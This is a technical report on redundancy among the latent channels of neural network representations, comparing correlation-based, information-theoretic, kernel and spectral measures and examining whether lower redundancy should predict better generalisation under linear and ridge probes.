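# Redundancy Among Learned Latent Channels: Does It Predict Generalisation, and How Does It Relate to Disentanglement Metrics?

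## What is a latent channel, and when are two of them redundant?

A latent channel is one position in the list of numbers that a neural network computes from an input. For example, a network might turn a photograph's many thousands of pixel values into a list of 512 numbers. "Latent" means that nobody measured the quantity directly. Training determines what each number represents, and often that has no name. Other writers call channels latent dimensions, units or neurons. Loosely speaking, two channels are redundant when knowing one tells you something about the other. Many researchers expect this overlap to be harmful, because a network that uses two channels for the same information has wasted one of them.

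The encoder is the part of the network that produces the list. It is a function f that turns an input x into a representation z = f(x), where z = (z₁, …, z_d) has d channels. An autoencoder adds a second network, the decoder, which maps z back to an approximation of x. Training lowers the reconstruction error, for instance the average squared difference between the original and rebuilt pixels, and requires no labels. The list is usually much shorter than the input, so the encoder can keep only part of the detail.

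People usually want a representation for a downstream task, which is a task they solve with it after training has finished. In *Diffused Redundancy in Pre-trained Representations*, Nanda, Speicher and colleagues (2023) took networks trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, and froze them. They then trained a single linear layer on the frozen channels to sort images from other collections, such as species of flower and breeds of pet. This layer, called a linear probe, can only weight the channels and add them up. Researchers use it because a more powerful classifier could memorise its way to a good score from almost any encoder that keeps its inputs distinct.

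"Generalisation" has three senses in this literature, and a score that correlates with one may not correlate with the others. The most familiar is accuracy on held-out data from the same source. For example, CIFAR-10, a standard set of small colour photographs in ten classes, has 50,000 images for training and 10,000 for testing. The second is transfer, the case just described, where an encoder trained on one problem is used for another. The third is handling new combinations of known things. *Compositional Generalization Requires Linear, Orthogonal Representations in Vision Embedding Models* (Uselis, Dittadi and Oh, 2026) gives the example of a model that has seen cats sitting on people but never a person on a cat, and must still recognise the person in both. If there are k concepts with n possible values each, there are nᵏ combinations. Ten concepts with ten values each make ten billion,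 so training data can cover only a small fraction of them.

### Correlation and independence

Variance measures how much a channel moves. Take the channel's distance from its own mean for every input, square it, and average. Covariance applies the same idea to a pair of channels a and b:

cov(a, b) = average of (a − mean of a) × (b − mean of b)

The covariance of two channels is positive when they tend to rise together, negative when one tends to fall as the other rises, and zero when there is no linear trend. Its size depends on the units, so statisticians divide it by the two standard deviations (the square roots of the variances) to get the correlation, which lies between −1 and 1. At either extreme, each channel is an exact linear function of the other.

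Independence is a stronger condition than zero correlation. Two channels are independent if learning the value of one doesn't change the probabilities for the other. Independent channels with finite variance have zero covariance, but the converse is false. For example, let a take the values −1, 0 and 1 equally often, and let b be the square of a. Then b is 1, 0 and 1, with a mean of 2/3. The products of their deviations from their means are −1/3, 0 and 1/3, so the covariance is zero even though a completely determines b. Guyon and Elisseeff (2003), in *An Introduction to Variable and Feature Selection*, likewise warn that ranking variables by their correlation with a target detects only linear dependence. Redundancy in the broad sense means any statistical dependence among channels, and correlation is the part of it that is easy to compute.

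### Factors and disentanglement

Redundancy concerns how channels relate to each other. A separate line of research, on disentanglement, studies how they relate to the generative factors of the data. Generative factors are the properties that vary between items in a dataset and together account for most of the differences. Examples from *Unsupervised Decomposition and Recombination with Discriminator-Driven Diffusion Models* (2026) include the colour and position of blocks in a simple scene, and hairstyle and expression in pictures of faces. A representation is disentangled when different factors occupy different channels, so that a new hairstyle changes some channels and a new expression changes others.

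Disentanglement has no unanimously accepted definition (Carbonneau, Zaïdi and colleagues, *Measuring Disentanglement*, 2022), and researchers have proposed many ways to score it. Most of these scores require knowing the true factors for each item. Correlations between channels are appealing largely because they can be computed from the channels alone.

### Three meanings of "redundant"

Calling two channels redundant can mean that they are correlated, that they carry the same factor, or that one could be removed without loss on some task. All three hold if channel 7 is an exact copy of channel 3 and a fresh probe is trained on the channels that remain after one is removed. In other cases, some may hold without the others, and much of the disagreement about whether redundancy is bad comes from people using the word in different senses.

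If an object's orientation is stored as a single number from 0 to 2π, two nearly identical orientations can land at opposite ends of the scale. Carbonneau and colleagues note that storing the sine and cosine of the angle removes this jump but spreads one factor over two channels. If all angles are equally common, the correlation between those channels is exactly zero (calculated for this report). They are still strongly dependent, since a sine of 0.6 leaves only 0.8 and −0.8 as possible values for the cosine. Neither channel can be dropped without losing information. For example, without the cosine, orientations of about 37 and 143 degrees look the same.

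Carbonneau and colleagues also give the reverse case, using photographs of fruit. Type of fruit and colour are different factors, but colour depends on type. If a representation had one channel for each factor, and each channel encoded only that factor, the two channels would still be dependent, even though neither duplicates the other. This dependence comes from the fruit themselves, and an encoder could remove it only by mixing the factors or discarding information.

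Correlated channels can also be worth keeping because averaging them reduces noise. Guyon and Elisseeff describe two classes of data centred at (−1, −1) and (1, 1), with independent noise of standard deviation 1 on each variable. The two variables differ only in their noise, and their correlation over the whole dataset is 0.5. Averaging them reduces the noise by a factor of √2. With classes of equal size, the best rule that uses one variable gets about 16% of cases wrong, and the best rule that uses both gets about 8% wrong (the correlation and error rates were calculated for this report). The second variable adds nothing only when the correlation is perfect.

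Whether a channel can be removed depends on what reads it. In *Frivolous Units*, Casper, Boix and colleagues (2019) distinguish redundant units, whose activity is a linear combination of other units, from prunable units, which can be deleted without much changing the network's output. They prove by construction that either can occur without the other. Suppose a network's output is the value u of one unit. Duplicate the unit and give the two copies output weights of 50.5 and −49.5 (numbers chosen here to illustrate their construction). The output is still u and the copies are perfectly correlated, but deleting the second one makes the output 50.5u. Now add a unit that is unrelated to all the others and give it an output weight of zero. It is not redundant, but deleting it leaves the output unchanged. The network needs both copies of the duplicated unit only while its weights stay fixed, since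 a newly trained probe would recover u from either copy.

The best-known figures on removable channels come from experiments that retrain the reader. Dalvi, Sajjad and colleagues (2020), in *Analyzing Redundancy in Pretrained Transformer Models*, studied the language models BERT and XLNet. They grouped neurons by the correlation of their activity, kept one neuron at random from each group, and trained classifiers on the neurons that were left. They could discard 85% of the neurons in BERT and 92% in XLNet with no loss of average accuracy. They call this general redundancy, because the grouping did not use any task, and contrast it with task-specific redundancy, where a neuron is irrelevant to a particular task. The distinction is not sharp, however. The groups behind those figures included neurons whose correlations averaged only about 0.3 in absolute value, so many of the discarded neurons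 were far from duplicates, and the tasks may not have needed what was distinctive about them.

Nanda and colleagues picked channels at random instead of grouping them. A linear probe on a random 20% of the 2,048 channels in the last hidden layer of ResNet50, an image classifier, came within 5% of the full layer's accuracy on CIFAR-10. The share of channels that can be removed varies greatly with the task. Keeping 90% of the full layer's accuracy allows 90% of the channels to be removed for CIFAR-10, half for CIFAR-100, with its 100 classes, and only 20% for a dataset of 102 kinds of flower. The encoder was the same each time, so no single score for the encoder could give the correct removable share for all three tasks. They also trained a version with a penalty on correlated activity, and the share of removable channels hardly changed. This suggests that removing correlation and removing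 spare capacity are different operations, though they tried the penalty at only one strength.

### Where the two expectations come from

The idea that a good code has little redundancy reached the study of learning through neuroscience. In *Possible Principles Underlying the Transformations of Sensory Messages* (1961), the Cambridge physiologist Horace Barlow asked what the relays between the sense organs and the brain are for. His hypothesis was that they recode sensory messages so that redundancy falls while comparatively little information is lost. He took his definition from information theory: redundancy is the fraction of a channel's capacity that the message does not use. ("Channel" here is the whole bundle of nerve fibres, not a single coordinate.)

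Barlow considered a relay with two input fibres and two output fibres. Each fibre either fires or stays silent at a given moment, so there are four possible input messages and 24 reversible ways of matching them to outputs. The most economical relay assigns silence in both fibres to the most common input and firing in both to the rarest. Barlow expected this to help learning as well as save impulses, because an animal looking for whatever predicts a reward could then search among events already sorted by how often they happen. He later argued in *Unsupervised Learning* (1989) that a representation with independent elements lets a learner form associations with logical combinations of the elements as well as with the elements themselves.

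In *Redundancy reduction revisited*, Barlow (2001) revised his proposal of forty years earlier. He judged that he had been right about the importance of redundancy but wrong to stress compression and economy in the number of neurons. One reason was that the two human optic nerves together contain about two million fibres, while the first visual area of the cortex has roughly a billion neurons. Capacity therefore grows far more than the information can, so redundancy must rise. The other reason was that a brain has to estimate how often things happen in order to learn. In a compressed code, every neuron fires for many different inputs, so the occurrences of any one input can't be counted cleanly. In the simpler of two models he built with Tony Gardner-Medwin, counting R different inputs reliably takes about R elements, whereas log₂ R are enough just to tell them apart. For 1,024 inputs, that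 means roughly a thousand elements instead of ten.

I think calling this a full reversal would misread the paper.

Barlow distinguished manifest redundancy, where some elements are active more often than others, from hidden redundancy, where elements depend on one another in ways that are hard to see. He came to welcome the manifest kind but still wanted as little of the hidden kind as possible, writing that dependences between elements should "either be absent, or easily obtained". This revision weakens the case for having few channels but leaves the case for independent channels largely intact. Bi, Zhu and Calhoun (2025), in *Redundancy as a Structural Information Principle for Learning and Generalization*, cite Barlow's 2001 paper for the view that redundant firing brings robustness and fault tolerance, although he expressly set aside the correction of internal errors there. They challenge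 the old ideal more directly, holding that learning from finite data works best at an intermediate level of redundancy.

Machine learning researchers hoped that disentanglement would make later tasks easier to learn and help models handle new combinations of factors. If colour has its own channel, a later task that depends only on colour can use that channel alone and should need fewer examples, and an unfamiliar pairing of colour and shape is still made of familiar parts. Carbonneau and colleagues list better predictions, smaller training sets, easier interpretation and improved fairness among the reported benefits. However, Uselis and colleagues call the evidence on new combinations mixed, and *TPR-Attention for Combinatorial Generalization* (2026) describes the relationship as unclear, citing models that score well on disentanglement but still fail when factors interact.

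In *Evaluating the Efficiency of Latent Spaces via the Coupling-Matrix*, Yavuz and Yanikoglu (2025) argue that overlapping channels reduce a representation's effective capacity and hinder generalisation. They argue that accuracy and reconstruction error reveal this overlap only indirectly, since either can be poor for other reasons. They propose measuring it directly, with an index computed from a matrix that links the channels to each other. If an index computed from the channels alone could predict how useful those channels will be, researchers could compare encoders before they had labelled data for the eventual task.

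## How is redundancy among channels measured?

Nearly every measure starts from a table with one row per input and one column per channel. For n inputs and d channels, this n × d table yields a d × d covariance matrix, which has the covariance of channels i and j in row i, column j, and each channel's variance on the diagonal. The correlation matrix C holds correlations instead, so its diagonal entries are all 1.

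A single pair of channels shows how the measures differ. The two channels are jointly Gaussian, each with variance 1, and their correlation is 0.6. Unless a source is named, the values for this pair and the other small examples in this section were calculated for this report.

### Squared correlations

The simplest measure is the average of the squared off-diagonal entries:

mean squared correlation = (1 / d(d − 1)) × Σ C_ij², summed over all i ≠ j

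Squaring the correlations between channels stops positive and negative values from cancelling. A pair with a correlation of 0.6 or −0.6 scores 0.36. A score of zero means that no two channels are linearly related.

Several training methods add a sum like this to the quantity a network minimises, to push its channels towards zero correlation. In *Reducing Overfitting in Deep Networks by Decorrelating Representations*, Cogswell, Ahmed and colleagues (2015) proposed a penalty called DeCov, which is half the sum of the squared off-diagonal covariances. For the pair, this is again 0.36. Because covariances depend on units, multiplying both channels by 10 raises the DeCov score to 3,600, although the correlation is still 0.6. The score can also fall just because activity shrinks, and Cogswell and colleagues point out that setting all the layer's weights to zero minimises it.

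Barlow Twins, named after the physiologist, uses correlations between two versions of the same image. Zbontar, Jing and colleagues (2021), in *Barlow Twins*, distort every training image twice, for example by cropping it and changing its colours, and pass both views through the same network. Here C_ij is the correlation between channel i on one view and channel j on the other. The loss is

Σ (1 − C_ii)² + λ Σ C_ij², with the second sum over i ≠ j

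The first sum rewards channels that respond in the same way to both views. The second is the redundancy term, and Zbontar and colleagues got their best results with λ = 0.005. Before weighting by λ, the pair scores 0.72 if the two views are identical, because the sum includes the pair's squared correlation twice, without averaging. When the views differ, the term counts only the overlap that remains after the distortions. If channels 3 and 7 are exact copies, but each channel's values on the two views correlate at only 0.5, the entry linking channel 3 to channel 7 is 0.5, even though their correlation within either view is 1.

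VICReg (Bardes, Ponce and LeCun, 2021) again uses covariances within each view. It sums the squared off-diagonal entries of the covariance matrix and divides by d, which gives 0.36 for the pair. The network could lower this score by shrinking its output, so a separate term penalises any channel whose standard deviation falls below 1.

These scores grow at different rates as channels are added. With 2,048 channels of variance 1 and a correlation of 0.1 between every pair, the mean squared correlation is 0.01, the VICReg term is about 20, the DeCov term is about 21,000 and the unweighted Barlow Twins term is about 42,000. Only the mean squared correlation can be compared across networks of different widths.

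Barlow Twins and VICReg also apply their penalties to the output of an extra network, often called a projector, which researchers discard after training. In both papers the encoder has 2,048 channels and the projector has 8,192. Bardes and colleagues argue that because the projector is nonlinear, decorrelating its outputs reduces dependence among the encoder's channels, not only their correlation. But a low penalty at the end of training does not directly measure redundancy among the encoder's channels, which are the ones used after training.

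### Dependence spread over several channels

A redundancy measure averaged over pairs of channels can be close to zero even when every channel is completely predictable from the rest. Zollikofer, Egressy and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Pairwise Correlations*, give an example in which all but one of the channels are independent and the last is their sum, rescaled to variance 1. With 100 independent channels, each has a correlation of 0.1 with the sum and zero with the others, so the mean squared correlation over all pairs is about 0.0002. Yet every channel is an exact linear combination of the other 100.

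Zollikofer and colleagues therefore measure how well the other channels predict each one. They standardise the channels, regress each one linearly on all the others, and subtract the mean squared error from 1. The average over channels, which they call linear redundancy, is 1 in the example with the sum and 0.36 for the correlated pair. Like the mean squared correlation, it is zero exactly when every pairwise correlation is zero, so the two measures detect the same kinds of relationship but differ in how they add up many weak ones.

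Measures that compare channels only in pairs can miss dependence among three or more. Suppose channels a and b are independent fair coin flips, and c is their exclusive-or, which is 1 if the flips differ and 0 if they match. Any two of the channels determine the third, but any two are also independent of each other, because their four possible combinations are equally likely. Any measure that averages dependence over pairs of channels must therefore give zero.

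To detect cases like this, Zollikofer and colleagues replace the linear regression with a small neural network and call the result nonlinear redundancy. With a network that can compute exclusive-or, the three coins score 1. The paper's demonstration uses two independent Gaussian channels, X and Y, and a third, Z = ½(X² − Y²). Zollikofer and colleagues give the nonlinear redundancy of these three channels as 1, but it should be 1/3. Knowing Y and Z reveals X² but not the sign of X, so the best prediction of X is still zero, and likewise for Y. Only Z can be predicted from the other two channels, so the average is 1/3. Their conclusion that nonlinear redundancy can be positive when linear redundancy is zero still holds.

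In trained image encoders, the three kinds of score mostly rise and fall together. Across the models and datasets that Zollikofer and colleagues tested, the correlation was 0.90 between average absolute correlation and linear redundancy, and 0.94 between linear and nonlinear redundancy. The contrived cases show what a score could miss, but in these networks the measures that need less compute gave much the same ordering.

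### Total correlation

Total correlation measures dependence of any form among any number of channels:

TC = Σ H(z_i) − H(z₁, …, z_d)

H is entropy, the average amount of information in an outcome, measured in nats when the logarithm is natural. A fair coin flip has an entropy of ln 2 ≈ 0.693 nats. In the exclusive-or example, the entropies of the three channels sum to 3 ln 2, but their joint entropy is only 2 ln 2 because they have four equally likely combinations. The total correlation is the difference, 0.693 nats, or one coin flip's worth of duplicated information. Total correlation is zero only if the channels are jointly independent.

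Estimating the joint entropy of hundreds of channels is difficult, so researchers often assume that the channels are jointly Gaussian. The formula then needs only the correlation matrix:

TC = −½ ln det C

For two channels with correlation ρ, the determinant of the correlation matrix is 1 − ρ². If |ρ| = 0.6, their redundancy is −½ ln 0.64 = 0.223 nats. If one channel is an exact copy of the other, the redundancy is infinite, because a continuous value can carry unlimited information and the copy repeats all of it.

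When correlations are weak, the Gaussian total correlation is close to ¼ Σ C_ij², summed over i ≠ j. Because this is again a sum of squared correlations, the penalties in the last section approximate total correlation for weakly dependent, roughly Gaussian channels of equal variance. For two channels with a correlation of 0.1, both formulas give 0.005. At a correlation of 0.6, the approximation gives 0.18 instead of 0.223, and at 0.9 it gives 0.405 instead of 0.830. Bi and colleagues derive the approximation correctly, but a later lemma in their paper has ½ where it should have ¼. The lemma is meant to give a lower bound on total correlation, but with ½ it would give 0.36 at a correlation of 0.6, which is above the true value of 0.223.

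The Gaussian assumption can make the measured redundancy too low or too high. The exclusive-or channels are uncorrelated, so the formula gives zero instead of the true value, 0.693. For two copies of one coin flip, the formula gives infinity, but the true value is again 0.693.

Log-determinants are also used in training. In *Learning Fingerprints for Medical Time Series with Redundancy-Constrained Information Maximization*, Li, He and colleagues (2026) compress heart and brain recordings into a fixed set of vectors and use a log-determinant penalty to keep the vectors different from each other. They show that minimising this penalty corresponds to minimising total correlation if the vectors are Gaussian. They also add the identity matrix inside the determinant, which keeps the log-determinant finite when two vectors coincide. The link to redundancy requires vectors of fixed length, since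 otherwise the network could reduce the penalty by making them longer.

### A family of divergences from independence

Bi and colleagues place total correlation in a wider family. For each combination of channel values, take the ratio t of its actual probability to the probability it would have if the channels were independent. Apply a convex function f with f(1) = 0, and average the results using the independent probabilities:

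R_f = average of f(p(z) / (p₁(z₁) × … × p_d(z_d)))

Choosing f(t) = t ln t gives total correlation. Choosing f(t) = ½(t − 1)² gives a measure based on squared deviations, which leads to the same ¼ Σ C_ij² when dependence is weak. In the exclusive-or example, four of the eight combinations have a ratio of 2, and the other four never occur, so their ratio is 0. Total correlation is then 0.693, and the squared-deviation measure is 0.5.

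Bi and colleagues state that R_f is zero only for independent channels. This is true only if f is strictly convex at 1, since f(t) = t − 1 meets their conditions but makes R_f zero for all channels. They also show that transforming each channel separately, for example by rounding it, can never raise R_f. A reversible transformation therefore leaves R_f unchanged, because undoing it can't raise R_f either.

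They count a spectral measure as a third member of the family, but it does not belong there, for reasons given in the section on spectral measures. This affects how to interpret their experiments, which vary the spectral measure.

### Distance correlation and HSIC

*Radial-VCReg* (Kuang, Dagade and colleagues, 2026) gives another example of dependence without correlation, a cloud of points in the shape of an X. Both channels have variance 1 and their covariance is zero, so VICReg's variance and covariance terms are at their minimum. Under gradient descent on those terms, the points kept their X shape. Adding a term that pushes the points' distances from the centre towards those of a Gaussian cloud turned the X into a round cloud. Kuang and colleagues prove that matching these distances is necessary but not sufficient for a Gaussian distribution.

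Nonlinear redundancy can also miss an X-shaped relationship between two channels, a and b. Suppose b equals a or −a with equal probability. The best prediction of b from a is zero for every value of a, so the score is zero, even though a determines the size of b exactly.

Distance correlation, introduced by Székely, Rizzo and Bakirov (2007), in *Measuring and testing dependence by correlation of distances*, is zero only if the two variables are independent. The calculation compares distances between inputs:

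1. For channel a, write down the absolute difference between its values for every pair of inputs.
2. From each entry, subtract the mean of its row and the mean of its column, then add the overall mean.
3. Do the same for channel b.
4. Multiply matching entries of the two tables and average the products. This gives the squared distance covariance.
5. Divide by the square root of the product of the same quantity for a with itself and for b with itself, then take the square root.

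Distance correlation lies between 0 and 1. In the earlier example where a is −1, 0 or 1 and b is its square, the ordinary correlation is zero. Step 4 gives 8/81 for a with b, 40/81 for a with itself and 16/81 for b with itself, so the distance correlation is about 0.56. For Gaussian pairs, Székely and colleagues prove that distance correlation never exceeds the absolute value of the ordinary correlation. The pair with correlation 0.6 has a distance correlation of 0.55.

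The Hilbert–Schmidt independence criterion (HSIC) uses similarity instead of distance. A kernel k gives two values a score that is high if they are close, such as exp(−(x − y)² / 2σ²), where the bandwidth σ sets what counts as close. For two channels,

HSIC = E[k(a, a′) k(b, b′)] + E[k(a, a′)] E[k(b, b′)] − 2 E[k(a, a′) k(b, b″)]

E means the average, and unmarked, primed and double-primed values come from three different inputs. The first term is large when inputs that are close in a also tend to be close in b, and the other two terms correct for how often this would happen by chance. With a bandwidth of 1, the pair scores about 0.017, while two identical channels would score only about 0.073. *Equivalence of distance-based and RKHS-based statistics in hypothesis testing* (2012) shows that distance covariance is HSIC with a particular choice of kernel.

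*Kernel-based Tests for Joint Independence* (Pfister, Bühlmann and colleagues, 2016) extends HSIC to any number of variables. With a suitable kernel, the extended measure, dHSIC, is zero only if the variables are jointly independent. For the exclusive-or channels, coded as −1 and 1, dHSIC is about 0.08 with a bandwidth of 1, while HSIC is zero for every pair. Distance correlation can also detect exclusive-or if one compares c with a and b together, because Székely and colleagues define it for vectors as well as single numbers.

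*Mitigating Shortcut Learning via Feature Disentanglement in Medical Imaging* (Müller and Berens, 2026) uses distance correlation as a penalty to discourage dependence between blocks of channels. In one of the paper's tasks, one block encodes signs of fluid around the lungs in chest X-rays and another encodes the patient's sex. The paper also tests maximum mean discrepancy (MMD), a kernel measure of how far apart two distributions are, as a substitute. Comparing the blocks' distributions in this way does not measure dependence, because if one block were an exact copy of the other, their distributions would match and the MMD would be essentially zero.

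### Spectral measures

Spectral measures quantify how many directions the channel values vary along. The eigenvalues λ₁, …, λ_d of the covariance matrix are the variances along the principal axes of these values. For the pair with correlation 0.6, the variance is 1.6 along the diagonal where the channels are equal and 0.4 along the perpendicular axis.

The effective rank turns the eigenvalues into shares that sum to 1 and takes the exponential of their entropy:

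effective rank = exp(−Σ p_i ln p_i), where p_i = λ_i / Σ λ_j

The effective rank is d when all d eigenvalues are equal and 1 when only one is nonzero. The pair's eigenvalues are 0.8 and 0.2 of their total, which gives an effective rank of 1.65.

*RankMe* (Garrido, Balestriero and colleagues, 2023) applies the same formula to the singular values of the table of outputs. Garrido and colleagues credit this definition to a 2007 paper by Roy and Vetterli. If every channel has mean zero, the singular values are proportional to the square roots of the eigenvalues. For the same cloud, the shares then become 2/3 and 1/3, and the RankMe score is 1.89. Because the two versions give different scores for the same cloud, a reported "effective rank" means little unless it is clear which one the researchers computed. Garrido and colleagues advise using RankMe only to compare runs of the same training method.

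Arputharaj, Jönsson and Eilertsen (2026), in *A Comparative Study of Label-free Representation Quality Metrics in Deep Learning*, put several spectral scores in common notation. The stable rank is the sum of the eigenvalues divided by the largest, which is 2/1.6 = 1.25 for the pair. They show that NE-Sum, another score, equals the stable rank when channels have mean zero. α-ReQ models the i-th largest eigenvalue as proportional to i^(−α) and estimates α as the steepness of a straight line fitted on logarithmic axes. For the pair, α = 2, since the second eigenvalue is a quarter of the first. With more channels, the estimate depends on which eigenvalues are included in the fit. Arputharaj and colleagues leave out the nine largest and the smallest 10%.

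Different scores depend on different parts of the spectrum. In the example of 100 independent channels and their sum, one eigenvalue is 2, one is 0 and the other 99 are 1. The effective rank is 99.6 out of 101, so it barely reflects that every channel is predictable from the others. The stable rank is 50.5, because it depends heavily on the largest eigenvalue. The Gaussian total correlation is infinite, because a single zero eigenvalue makes the determinant zero.

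More seriously, spectral scores cannot distinguish redundancy from unequal variance. Two independent Gaussian channels with variances of 1.6 and 0.4 have an effective rank of 1.65, a RankMe of 1.89 and a stable rank of 1.25, the same as the correlated pair. Yet their correlation, total correlation and distance correlation are all zero. The spectral scores match because rotating one distribution by 45 degrees produces the other, and rotation leaves the eigenvalues unchanged.

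The spectral redundancy of Bi and colleagues, 1 − (effective rank / d), is therefore not a divergence from independence. It is 0.175 for both pairs, although one pair is independent.

Standardising the channels first removes the ambiguity. The effective rank of the correlated pair stays at 1.65, while that of the independent pair rises to 2. For standardised channels, the average of (λ_i − 1)² equals VICReg's covariance term, so uneven eigenvalues reflect only correlation. Unequal variance may still matter, since a channel that barely varies can be hard to use, but that is a separate problem from redundancy.

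RankMe's formula doesn't subtract the channel means either. If the data aren't centred first, adding 3 to both channels of the correlated pair lowers the RankMe score from 1.89 to 1.46, even though the relationship between the channels hasn't changed.

### Which changes leave each measure the same?

A measure is easier to interpret if we know which changes to the channels don't change its value. Rescaling multiplies one channel by a constant. Rotation turns the cloud of data points about its centre, so each new channel is a mixture of the old ones. Whitening is a linear transformation that makes all channels uncorrelated and gives each a variance of 1. The table assumes that channels have mean zero.

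| Measure | Rescaling one channel | Rotation | Value after whitening |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean squared correlation | Same | Changes | 0 |
| DeCov and VICReg covariance terms | Changes | Changes | 0 |
| Barlow Twins redundancy term | Same | Changes | 0 if the views are identical |
| Linear redundancy | Same | Changes | 0 |
| Gaussian total correlation | Same | Changes | 0 |
| Exact total correlation | Same | Changes | Can be above 0 |
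| Distance correlation between channels | Same | Changes | Can be above 0 |
| HSIC with a fixed bandwidth | Changes | Changes | Can be above 0 |
| Effective rank, RankMe, stable rank | Changes | Same | d, the maximum |
| α | Changes | Same | 0 |

With a fixed bandwidth, HSIC changes with the scale of the data. Multiplying both channels of the correlated pair by 10 lowers HSIC from 0.017 to less than 0.001. Choosing the bandwidth in proportion to each channel's spread avoids this.

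Rotation matters most when comparing redundancy with disentanglement. If each channel encodes one factor, a rotation can mix all the factors without changing any spectral score, so spectral measures can't show whether factors have separate channels. The other measures depend on the choice of channels, but a low redundancy score doesn't guarantee that the factors are separate. Whitened channels stay uncorrelated under any rotation, so zero correlation is compatible with infinitely many ways of mixing the factors.

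### Errors from finite samples

The sample correlation between two independent channels is almost never exactly zero. With n inputs, it is typically about 1/√n in size, positive or negative, which is 0.1 for 100 inputs. Squaring makes these chance values positive, so the mean squared correlation of independent channels is about 1/n instead of zero.

Sampling error adds up when a score sums over many pairs. VICReg's default settings use 8,192 projector outputs and batches of 2,048 images. If the outputs were independent with variance 1, the covariance term would still average about 4. For 512 independent channels and 10,000 inputs, the quadratic approximation to the Gaussian total correlation gives about 6.5 nats, although the true value is zero. With no more inputs than channels, the sample correlation matrix has determinant zero, so the log-determinant estimate of total correlation is infinite.

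Regression overfits in a similar way. A regression fitted on 1,000 inputs to predict one channel from 511 independent ones appears to explain about half of that channel's variance. Zollikofer and colleagues avoid this by fitting their predictors on 80% of the data and scoring them on the rest.

Spectral scores tend to underestimate the number of directions, because chance makes some sample eigenvalues larger than others. Garrido and colleagues use 25,600 inputs, which they find give a highly accurate estimate of RankMe. For 2,048 independent channels of equal variance, that many inputs would give a RankMe of about 2,030 and an effective rank of about 1,970. The stable rank would be only about 1,240, because it divides by the largest eigenvalue, which chance inflates the most.

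The usual sample versions of distance covariance and HSIC can't be negative, so they too average above zero for independent channels. A remedy for nearly all these measures is to shuffle each channel's values separately across the inputs and compute the score again. Shuffling keeps each channel's own distribution but breaks its links with the others, so the new score shows roughly what independent channels would score at that sample size. Pfister and colleagues repeat this shuffling to test whether a dHSIC score is larger than chance would produce.

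## Is there a theoretical reason to expect less redundancy to mean better generalisation?

The usual argument is about capacity. Rearranging the definition of total correlation gives

H(z₁, …, z_d) = Σ H(z_i) − TC

If each channel's own entropy is fixed, the joint entropy is highest when the total correlation is zero, which means that the channels are independent. For an encoder with discrete channels and no randomness of its own, the joint entropy is exactly the information that the representation holds about the input. Four independent coin-flip channels hold four bits, while two pairs of copies hold only two. This is the sense in which Yavuz and Yanikoglu argue that overlapping channels reduce effective capacity. (Worked numbers in this section are calculations made for this report unless a source is named.)

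This argument has a gap, because channels can carry more information about the input without carrying more about the task. Suppose the task is to detect dogs. Two copies of a channel that records whether there is a dog hold at most one bit between them, but that bit is all the task requires. Two independent channels that record whether the photograph was taken indoors and whether the flash fired can hold two bits without helping to detect dogs. Removing redundancy lets the channels hold more information, but the training objective determines what that information is.

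### Remixing the channels doesn't change an unpenalised probe

A linear probe predicts wᵀz + b from the channels z. If we replace z with z′ = Az, where A is any invertible matrix, the weights w′ = (A⁻¹)ᵀw give the same predictions as before. Probes on z and z′ can therefore produce the same set of functions, and least-squares fitting minimises training error over that set. If there are enough examples to make the best-fitting function unique, the two probes make identical predictions on every new input.

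Whitening is one such remixing. Applied to the pair of channels with correlation 0.6 from the previous section, it lowers the mean squared correlation from 0.36 to 0 without changing any prediction. Another remixing could raise the correlation to 0.99, and the predictions would still be the same. In *Whitening and Second Order Optimization Both Make Information in the Dataset Unusable*, Wadia, Duckworth and colleagues (2020) note the same invariance for least squares with more examples than dimensions.

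Linear coupling therefore can't cause poor accuracy for this kind of probe. It could still correlate with poor accuracy across a set of encoders, if whatever made the channels overlap also made them less informative. In that case, whitening the channels would improve the redundancy score without making the channels more informative.

### With a penalty, the spectrum matters

Researchers often add a ridge penalty, which discourages large weights. Suppose the probe minimises the average squared error plus 0.4 times the squared length of its weight vector w. With plenty of data, it retains a fraction λ_i / (λ_i + 0.4) of the signal along a principal axis with eigenvalue λ_i. The correlated pair has eigenvalues 1.6 and 0.4, and whitening makes both equal to 1.

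| Where the target lies | Signal kept before whitening | Signal kept after whitening | Error before | Error after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Axis with eigenvalue 1.6 | 0.80 | 0.71 | 0.04 | 0.08 |
| Axis with eigenvalue 0.4 | 0.50 | 0.71 | 0.25 | 0.08 |

The errors are fractions of the target's variance. Whitening doubles the error for a target on the main axis and cuts it by two thirds for a target on the minor axis. For a target that lies partly on both axes, whitening lowers the error unless more than about 80% of the target's variance is on the main axis.

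Two independent channels with variances of 1.6 and 0.4 would give the same table, because rotating the channels doesn't change the length of w. A ridge probe's performance depends on how uneven the spectrum is and where the target lies in it, and correlation affects performance only by making the spectrum uneven.

*Spectral Bias and Task-Model Alignment Explain Generalization in Kernel Regression* (Canatar, Bordelon and Pehlevan, 2020) extends this picture to limited data. Its theory covers linear regression and some infinitely wide neural networks. After P training examples, the average prediction keeps a share Pη / (Pη + κ) of the target's component along a direction with eigenvalue η. This is the ridge formula with a penalty of κ/P, where κ is at least as large as the explicit penalty. Even without an explicit penalty, κ stays above zero if there are fewer examples than directions. A shortage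 of labels therefore acts like a penalty, and directions with high variance are learned first.

Task-model alignment is the match between the target and the high-variance directions. It is measured by the share of the target's variance that the first few directions carry. In one experiment on handwritten digits, the eigenvalues were very similar for telling 0 from 1 and for telling 8 from 9, but the error fell faster for 0 and 1, where the leading directions carried more of the target. A score computed from the eigenvalues alone would not have predicted this difference.

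The effect can be large. With 1,000 directions of equal variance, 100 examples with noise-free labels and no explicit penalty, Canatar and colleagues' formula gives an error of 90% of the target's variance, wherever the target lies. If the total variance stays the same but half of it is in ten directions, the error is about 1% when the target lies within those ten, 99% when it lies within the other 990, and 98% when it is spread evenly over all 1,000. Equal variance is therefore safer when the target could be anywhere, but it gives a much larger error when the highest-variance directions already contain the target.

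Noisy labels also favour an uneven spectrum in some cases. In *Benign Overfitting in Linear Regression*, Bartlett, Long and colleagues (2019) study when the shortest weight vector that fits noisy training labels exactly can still predict almost as well as possible. Overfitting is harmless only if the sum of the eigenvalues divided by the largest one (the stable rank) is small compared with the number of examples. There must also be far more low-variance directions than examples, so that the noise is spread thinly over directions that hardly affect predictions.

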